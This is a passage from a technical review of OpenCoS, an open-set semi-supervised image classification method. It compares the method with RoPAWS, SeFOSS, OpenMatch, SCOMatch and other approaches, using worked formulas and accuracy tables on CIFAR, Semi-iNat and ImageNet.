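In another test, Park and colleagues checked whether the soft labels contain information about the known classes. They trained a network from scratch on only out-of-class images and their soft labels, then tested it on the labeled classes. The soft labels came from prototypes with four labels per class.

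| Test classes | Training images | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six CIFAR-10 animals | CIFAR-10 vehicles | 39.76% | 17% |
| All of CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 25.97% | 10% |
| All of CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 21.19% | 10% |

A network that had trained only on pictures of vehicles could tell six animals apart far better than chance, so the soft labels clearly carry information to it from the SimCLR model, which had trained on the animals. But in OpenCoS the classifier starts from the same SimCLR model, so it may already have most of this information. Oddly, house numbers worked slightly better than TinyImageNet, which has the gazelles, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

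### Discard the images or use them?

Kong and colleagues describe detecting out-of-class images and suppressing their influence as a major trend in the field. Another option is to add a class for these images to the classifier. According to *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026), IOMatch puts all unseen classes into one new class, while SCOMatch forms such a class only from images it can reliably identify as out-of-class. The classifier in OpenCoS has only the known classes.

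In *RoPAWS*, Mo, Su and colleagues (2023) argue against filtering because it discards images that could improve the representation and can't distinguish an unseen class from an unusual example of a known one. Sangwoo Mo, a co-author of *CSI* from KAIST, did the work during an internship at Meta, and Shin is not an author. The paper counts OpenCoS among the filtering methods, which is only partly right because OpenCoS also learns from the images it filters out of its semi-supervised loss.

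RoPAWS has no hard threshold. Its predecessor, PAWS, classifies an image by a vote among the labeled images, weighted by similarity. A pizza is close to none of them, but the votes must add up to 1, so the least distant ones decide. RoPAWS lets the other unlabeled images in the batch vote too. Their labels are unknown, so it solves for all of them at once:

$$Q = AP + BQ \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = (I-B)^{-1}AP$$

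P holds the known labels, Q holds the unknown ones, and A and B hold the voting weights of labeled and unlabeled images. RoPAWS first multiplies each image's weights by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the image gets farther from its nearest labeled neighbor. It then spreads any probability missing from Q evenly over the classes.

Suppose a batch contains many similar pizza images. Each gives 10% of its voting weight to labeled images and 90% to other pizzas, and the multiplier is 0.5. The labels then determine only 0.05 / (1 − 0.45), or 9%, of a pizza's target, and the other 91% is uniform. This target resembles OpenCoS's soft label, but Mo and colleagues worry that uniform targets can make a classifier too unsure in general. They therefore also reduce the weight of uncertain images in the loss, to about 0.09 for this pizza in their default setting, which comes much closer to ignoring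 it. OpenCoS gives all rejected images the same weight.

The reduced weight made a modest difference. On Semi-iNat, the collection of nature photographs with 810 labeled species, removing it lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 42.3%. In a direct comparison with OpenCoS's published results at 25 labels per class, RoPAWS did better on all four benchmarks:

| Labeled classes | Out-of-class images | OpenCoS | RoPAWS |
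|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 49.2% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 54.0% | 59.8% |

RoPAWS did this without SimCLR pre-training. The training procedures and networks differ too much to attribute the gap to the treatment of out-of-class images.

Semi-iNat is a better test of whether such images are worth keeping because it has two unlabeled sets. One contains about 91,000 images of the labeled species, and the other adds about 222,000 images of other species. When RoPAWS trained from scratch, the larger set raised its accuracy from 39.4% to 43.0%. When it started from a model pre-trained on ImageNet, the larger set lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 44.3%. The extra images seem to help when a network still has to learn general visual features, but to hurt when it has already learned them in pre-training.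 This is a reason for caution in OpenCoS's second stage, because its classifier also starts from a pre-trained model.

If the benefit lies in the representation, a method could use out-of-class images without giving them any kind of label. *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2023) does this throughout training. Its method, SeFOSS, trains the network to produce similar features for a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each unlabeled image. SeFOSS also uses pseudo-labels for images that seem in-class and a separate loss for those that seem out-of-class, but neither matters much for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-class data, the network reached 93.87% accuracy with the feature loss alone and 93.73% with the full method.

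OpenCoS uses out-of-class images in a similar way in its SimCLR pre-training stage, with mixed results. Park and colleagues pre-trained with and without these images, then trained a linear classifier on the features with four labels per class. Including TinyImageNet images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 58.20%, but including images of house numbers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 25.17% to 22.86%.

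Wallin and colleagues also dispute that out-of-class images do much harm. In nearly all their tests, plain FixMatch was more accurate on the known classes than every method designed for open-set data. They suspect that earlier papers got worse results with FixMatch because those papers changed its original settings, for example by training for fewer steps. Park and colleagues did change the settings, but they report that the original ones did worse in their tests.

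The conditions also differed. Wallin and colleagues used at least 25 labels per class, and roughly half of the unlabeled images in their main CIFAR tests were out-of-class. In most of OpenCoS's CIFAR benchmarks, 80% of the unlabeled images are out-of-class, and the hardest benchmarks have four labels per class. FixMatch may well fail only under the harsher conditions. A controlled test by He and colleagues, in which FixMatch lost 25 points with ten labels per class, also suggests this.

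Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* that filtering unlabeled images loses difficult in-class ones, while training on all of them can produce updates that undo what the model learns from labeled images. They compared the gradients from unlabeled images with the direction that correct supervision would give. Difficult in-class images with wrong labels often produced gradients that pointed against this direction. Gradients from out-of-class images were mostly perpendicular to it, so they add noise, which can do harm in large amounts, but don't systematically push the wrong way.

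By this account, labeling a cat "dog" can be worse than labeling a pizza "dog". For OpenCoS, the pseudo-labels would then be riskier than the soft labels, which fits the better results on CIFAR-100 with fewer pseudo-labels. The account also suggests that it is better to give a wrongly rejected cat a label of 88% cat than to put it in a class for unknown objects.

Chen and colleagues' remedy leaves the labels alone and changes the update. Let g_s be the gradient from the labeled images and g_u the one from the unlabeled images. If the two point in opposing directions, so that their dot product is negative, the method removes the opposing part:

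$$\tilde g_u = g_u - \frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

For example, if g_s = (1, 0) and g_u = (−0.5, 2), the corrected gradient is (0, 2). Adding the correction to three existing methods raised accuracy on CIFAR by up to 2 points, but by less than one point in 22 of 27 comparisons. The correction can only be as good as g_s, which is unreliable when it is computed from a few dozen labels.

### A broader category instead of a mixture

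All these methods describe a gazelle in terms of the known classes, group it with everything else unknown, or give it no label. A method could instead label it a hoofed mammal. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) does this with a known tree of categories. The problem goes back to work on hierarchical novelty detection that Shin co-authored in 2018, which used no unlabeled images.

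Their method, SemiHOC, adds up the predicted probabilities of all the classes under a branch of the tree and assigns the image to that branch if the sum exceeds 0.95. If the gazelle's soft label were such a prediction, deer and horse would total 94.5%, just below the threshold for "hoofed mammal". A broader branch, such as "mammal", would probably exceed it.

SemiHOC has a separate classifier for each level of the tree. An image labeled "mammal" trains the classifiers down to that level but not the more detailed ones. So if the image shows a gazelle, SemiHOC doesn't train any classifier to label it as a deer or a horse.

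The model still becomes overconfident as training continues, assigning out-of-class images to ever narrower branches, much as FixMatch labels pizzas as dogs. Correct assignments to a branch mostly come early and wrong ones later, so SemiHOC stops making new assignments to a branch after the initial burst.

The paper also tests how much correct labels for unseen classes could improve predictions on known ones. On iNaturalist19, a dataset of species, a model with the true labels of all in-class images was off by an average of 0.72 steps in the tree on known species. Adding the correct branch for every out-of-class image reduced this error to 0.58. SemiHOC has to guess the branches. With ten labels per class, its error on known species was 0.81, barely better than the 0.82 of a model that used no unlabeled images. With 50 labels per class, the errors were 0.64 for SemiHOC and 0.71 for the other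 model.

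## What the accuracy tests show

Park and colleagues compared OpenCoS with ten other methods for training a classifier on the same images. Three of these turn the SimCLR model into a classifier in simple ways, such as fitting a linear classifier on its frozen features. MixMatch, ReMixMatch and FixMatch are ordinary semi-supervised methods. UASD, RealMix, DS3L and OpenMatch try to detect out-of-class images and reduce their influence. To make the comparison fair, the team rewrote every method in one code base, used the same large network (ResNet-50) and started every method from a SimCLR model.

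Each CIFAR test has 50,000 training images, with labels for only 4 or 25 per class. In most tests, 10,000 images come from the labeled classes and the other 40,000 are house numbers or TinyImageNet photographs. In CIFAR-Animals, only 40% of the images come from outside the labeled classes. The figures below are median accuracies, averaged over three runs with different labeled images.

### Results on CIFAR

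With four labels per class, the main results were:

| Method | CIFAR-Animals | CIFAR-10 + house numbers | CIFAR-10 + TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 + house numbers | CIFAR-100 + TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on SimCLR features | 65.58% | 56.89% | 58.20% | 22.86% | 27.93% |
| OpenMatch-ft | 52.09% | 55.93% | 62.71% | 14.85% | 17.82% |
| FixMatch-ft | 34.94% | 32.70% | 35.99% | 23.56% | 30.70% |
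| FixMatch-ft + OpenCoS | 73.09% | 50.23% | 55.12% | 23.57% | 30.66% |
| ReMixMatch-ft | 47.61% | 24.56% | 28.51% | 9.36% | 22.33% |
| ReMixMatch-ft + OpenCoS | 81.29% | 66.42% | 69.38% | 30.29% | 36.79% |

OpenCoS with ReMixMatch came first on all five tasks, by 6 to 14 points over the best alternative. With 25 labels per class, it again came first on all five, by 1 to 5 points. The runner-up varied by task among OpenMatch, FixMatch, MixMatch, RealMix and the simple SimCLR classifiers. OpenCoS's consistency is a strength because someone with few labels can't easily find out which alternative suits their data.

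Some of the margins are uncertain. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers, OpenCoS's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across the three runs, so its 9.5-point lead over the linear classifier is only about two standard errors.

The linear classifier did surprisingly well, even though it isn't trained on the unlabeled images after the SimCLR stage. With four labels per class, at most one of the seven pre-trained semi-supervised and open-set methods beat it on each task.

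### How much of the gain is repaired damage?

On CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet, OpenCoS raises ReMixMatch-ft's accuracy from 28.51% to 69.38%. The 40,000 out-of-class photographs don't explain the low starting accuracy, because ReMixMatch-ft reached only 28.15% when Park and colleagues left them out of both the SimCLR stage and the later training. ReMixMatch-ft presumably failed on this task because four labels per class were too few for it.

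This makes another of their results puzzling. ReMixMatch reached 28.15% with exactly the 10,000 in-class images that a perfect detector would give it. Yet in the component test on CIFAR-10 with house numbers, leaving out the images that OpenCoS's imperfect detector rejected was enough to reach 50.87%. Pre-training on the house numbers as well can hardly explain the gap, since it improved the linear classifier by less than two points. The strict detector may help by keeping only the images closest to the prototypes, which are the easiest to label correctly, but the threshold tests on CIFAR-Animals count against this, because a loose threshold that kept nearly all the animals gave the same accuracy. Park and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

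The linear classifier is therefore a better baseline than ReMixMatch-ft. Its accuracy is what a user would already have after the SimCLR stage, with almost no further work. OpenCoS's second stage still adds a large gain over it, between 7 and 16 points with four labels per class and between 7 and 11 with 25. A recent result on a related task also supports continuing to use the unlabeled data after pre-training. SemiHOC, the hierarchical method of Wallin and colleagues, outperformed label-free pre-training followed by training on the labeled data alone.

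Out-of-class images seem to account for more of the loss in accuracy when labels are less scarce. With 25 labels per class, Park and colleagues raised the share of TinyImageNet images in the unlabeled data from zero to 80%. The accuracy of ReMixMatch trained from scratch fell quickly. Starting from SimCLR delayed the decline, but the advantage had disappeared at 80%. OpenCoS avoided most of the loss. Some of the decline must be due to the number of in-class images, which fell from 50,000 to 10,000 as the share of TinyImageNet images rose.

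### OpenCoS with FixMatch

OpenCoS is meant to work with any semi-supervised method. For the main results, Park and colleagues used ReMixMatch on CIFAR and FixMatch on ImageNet because those combinations tended to perform better. The choice greatly affects the results. With FixMatch and four labels per class, OpenCoS is less accurate than the linear classifier on both CIFAR-10 tasks, and on CIFAR-100 it changes FixMatch-ft's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

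On the CIFAR-10 tasks, FixMatch-ft reached a higher peak accuracy during training without OpenCoS than with it (55.58% against 54.23% in the house-number test, and 63.35% against 59.33% in the TinyImageNet test). OpenCoS therefore mainly stops FixMatch from deteriorating on these tasks. With ReMixMatch, it also raises the peak, from 55.68% to 70.02% in the TinyImageNet test.

(One sentence in the appendix of *OpenCoS* gives FixMatch's improvement on CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet as 34.94% to 73.09%. Those are the CIFAR-Animals figures. The correct ones are 35.99% and 55.12%.)

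### ImageNet

For a larger test, Park and colleagues formed nine groups of related ImageNet classes, such as 118 breeds of dog or 11 kinds of scenery. They took the labeled classes from one group at a time, with 25 labels per class, and used the rest of ImageNet's training images as unlabeled data, of which between 88% and 99% were out-of-class. They ran the tests with SimCLR features and again with DINO, a newer label-free method, on a vision transformer.

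| Labeled group | Linear classifier, SimCLR | FixMatch-ft, SimCLR | + OpenCoS, SimCLR | FixMatch-ft, DINO | + OpenCoS, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 43.02% | 49.69% | 50.54% | 63.29% | 65.92% |
| Reptile | 51.76% | 54.35% | 56.89% | 64.35% | 66.76% |
| Produce | 64.76% | 67.43% | 71.70% | 79.18% | 80.94% |
| Bird | 75.81% | 78.73% | 81.68% | 88.57% | 90.89% |
| Insect | 59.90% | 62.53% | 65.73% | 75.13% | 76.90% |
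| Food | 56.53% | 54.84% | 60.46% | 66.95% | 72.00% |
| Primate | 53.67% | 57.70% | 60.89% | 73.07% | 76.37% |
| Aquatic | 68.41% | 69.79% | 73.23% | 76.72% | 80.21% |
| Scenery | 64.73% | 64.12% | 67.33% | 68.36% | 69.82% |

OpenCoS improved FixMatch-ft in every group, by 0.85 to 5.62 points with SimCLR and by 1.46 to 5.05 with DINO. The smallest gain, on dogs, is within the variation between runs. With ReMixMatch the gains were much smaller, from 0.05 to 1.42 points.

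Better features raised accuracy far more than OpenCoS did. Replacing SimCLR and its network with DINO and the transformer raised the accuracy of FixMatch-ft without OpenCoS by about 11 points on average, more than three times what OpenCoS added with SimCLR. FixMatch-ft with DINO beat OpenCoS with SimCLR in all nine groups. Park and colleagues give no result for a linear classifier on DINO features, so it is unclear how much the second stage adds with these features.

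FixMatch-ft also held up much better on ImageNet than on CIFAR, even though a larger share of the images was out-of-class. It beat a SimCLR model fine-tuned on the labels alone in all nine groups. One likely reason is that training was only a tenth as long (about 330,000 samples, compared with 3.3 million on CIFAR), so wrong pseudo-labels had less time to accumulate.

On ImageNet, OpenCoS keeps the detected images in FixMatch's loss, so the gains in the table come from adding pseudo-labels and treating these images separately, not from filtering FixMatch's data.

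A later experiment supports that choice. In *SSB*, Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) trained their classifier on every confident pseudo-label, whether or not the image belonged to a known class. On the six-animal task with 25 labels per class, its accuracy was 91.65%. When they used the true labels to remove every pseudo-labeled vehicle, accuracy fell to 88.28%. They suggest that such images add variety to the training data for the known classes. In their CIFAR-100 examples, the images that the classifier most confidently mistook for "sea" had the sea in the background.

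### The comparison with OpenMatch

OpenMatch was often the strongest open-set rival on CIFAR-10. As Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, describe it, the method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each labeled class. For a labeled image x of class y, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(\text{in}\mid x)\;-\;\min_{j\neq y}\,\log p_j(\text{out}\mid x)$$

where p_j(in | x) is the probability that x belongs to class j, and p_j(out | x) is the probability that it doesn't. The first term trains the correct class to accept the image. The second trains the wrong class that comes closest to accepting it to reject it. On unlabeled images, OpenMatch also trains these classifiers to give similar scores to two altered copies, without sharpening them. It then runs FixMatch on the images that pass. An image passes if the classifier for its most probable class gives it at least a 50% chance of belonging.

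Park and colleagues report that OpenCoS beats OpenMatch on CIFAR-Animals with 50 labels per class, 92.1% to 89.6%. They probably took the 89.6% from *OpenMatch*, which reports a 10.4% error rate with the same standard deviation. There, Saito and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-2, a small network with 1.5 million parameters, from scratch. OpenCoS used SimCLR pre-training and the much larger ResNet-50, so its 2.5-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better method.

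Saito and colleagues tried starting OpenMatch from SimCLR, but only on the small network, and found no clear difference (an error of 10.6% with SimCLR and 10.4% without). The comparison at 25 labels per class is fairer because both methods used a pre-trained ResNet-50. OpenCoS reached 87.15% accuracy and OpenMatch 86.14%. OpenCoS's clear advantage on this task is at four labels per class, where it reached 81.29% and OpenMatch 52.09%.

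OpenCoS is also less accurate on a smaller network. Park and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test with TinyImageNet on a Wide ResNet-28-2, though with only one run per method. OpenCoS still came first, with 26.51% accuracy at four labels per class and 47.15% at 25, compared with 36.38% and 55.74% on ResNet-50. SimCLR pre-training gave the other methods little overall benefit on the small network, and it lowered FixMatch's accuracy from 44.33% to 36.84% with 25 labels per class. Park and colleagues therefore name small networks as the method's main limitation. They also raise a privacy concern, because large unlabeled collections may contain sensitive images such as faces, and a method that needs few labels makes these easier to classify.

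### The same task in other papers

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of OpenCoS, although the lab's code is public. Later papers mostly compare their methods with methods other than OpenCoS. Fan and colleagues cite it but leave it out of their main comparisons, and Chen and colleagues don't include it in their 2026 list of open-set baselines.

Several teams have used the six-animal task with the same classes and number of labels, so their results can be roughly compared. The highest figures below come from *SCOMatch* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). To build its extra class for unknown images, the method takes the unlabeled image in each batch with the lowest probability for any known class and adds it to a short queue of examples. New examples replace older ones, so early mistakes do not stay for long.

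| Method | Tested by | Network | 25 labels per class | 50 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | Saito and colleagues | small, from scratch | – | 56.8% |
| FixMatch | Wang and colleagues | small | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| FixMatch-ft | Park and colleagues | ResNet-50, SimCLR | 69.9% | – |
| OpenMatch | Saito and colleagues | small, from scratch | – | 89.6% |
| OpenMatch | Wang and colleagues | small | 54.9% | 91.3% |
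| OpenMatch-ft | Park and colleagues | ResNet-50, SimCLR | 86.1% | – |
| IOMatch | Wang and colleagues | small | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| SCOMatch | Wang and colleagues | small | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| ReMixMatch-ft + OpenCoS | Park and colleagues | ResNet-50, SimCLR | 87.2% | 92.1% |

With 50 labels per class on the same type of network, Saito and colleagues got 56.8% for plain FixMatch, while Wang and colleagues got 91.3%. Their figures for OpenMatch differ by less than two points, so the task can't explain the 35-point gap for FixMatch. The cause is probably how each team ran FixMatch. Saito and colleagues, for instance, had added their own detector to it to measure how well it recognized unfamiliar images.

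With 25 labels per class, OpenCoS did worse on a large pre-trained network than FixMatch did on a small one in Wang and colleagues' tests, which weakens the case for OpenCoS on this task. OpenCoS may therefore be partly making up for poorly chosen training settings. Park and colleagues used the smaller unlabeled batches, which did better in their tests, but they also used different image alterations and no weight decay (a standard way of limiting overfitting). The papers may also differ in which saved model they report, and that choice can change FixMatch's result by many points.

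OpenMatch shows the opposite pattern. Its accuracy was only 54.9% in Wang and colleagues' test with 25 labels per class but 86.1% in Park and colleagues' version, so the pre-trained ResNet-50 may have helped it considerably. When Fan and colleagues filtered images with an OpenMatch-style detector at 25 labels per class, it let through only 0.29% of the unlabeled data, which likely explains the low score.

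The comparison covers only OpenCoS's mildest mixture. The harder CIFAR tests have no close counterpart in these later papers.

### Unfamiliar test images and unequal classes

OpenCoS's accuracy tests use only images from the labeled classes. In real use, a classifier trained to recognize cats and dogs may be shown a pizza, and it would be useful if it could reject the image instead of labeling it a cat or a dog. *OpenMatch*, *SSB* and *SCOMatch* measure this ability using AUROC on test images from known and unknown classes.

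A model can classify the known classes accurately and still fail to detect unseen ones. In Wang and colleagues' runs of the six-animal test with 25 labels per class, FixMatch was 91.9% accurate, but its AUROC was only 37.4%, which is worse than guessing. It was usually more confident about a vehicle than about an animal. SCOMatch's AUROC was 99.9%.

Rejecting kinds of images that never appeared in training is harder. OpenMatch averaged 95.0% on four datasets of such images after training with 100 labels per class, compared with 91.6% for a model trained with all the labels. But Fan and colleagues report that SSB still does much worse on such images than on the unknown classes in its training data. According to *Unsupervised Learning for Class Distribution Mismatch* (2025), OpenMatch classifies the known classes of TinyImageNet well but is poor at grouping everything else as "other".

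It is hard to predict how well OpenCoS would reject test images from unseen classes. It gives pizzas nearly uniform soft labels, which should make the classifier unsure about them and help it reject them. But a gazelle's soft label is 78% deer, so training on it would make the classifier fairly confident that gazelles are deer. A user could also keep the SimCLR model and apply OpenCoS's detector to each test image, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

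They also left unequal class sizes to future work. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, from October 2026, tests methods on unlabeled data that contain unknown classes and in which some known classes are up to 100 times larger than others. OpenCoS is not among its thirteen baselines, and the results for other open-set methods are mixed. With ten labels per class, IOMatch beat FreeMatch, an ordinary semi-supervised method with an adaptive confidence threshold, by 67.3% to 64.5% on CIFAR-10. But IOMatch reached 7.6% on Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes, compared with 19.6% for FreeMatch, and 9.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 27.4%. SCOMatch and CaliMatch also fell well below FreeMatch on both of these harder datasets.

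OpenCoS with ReMixMatch has a weakness when class frequencies differ between the labeled and unlabeled sets. ReMixMatch rescales its predictions to match the labeled class frequencies. If the labeled set has as many cats as dogs but the unlabeled set has 100 times as many cats as dogs, this rescaling would shift the predictions for many cats toward "dog". Park and colleagues did not combine OpenCoS with DARP, the lab's own method for known classes of unequal size.
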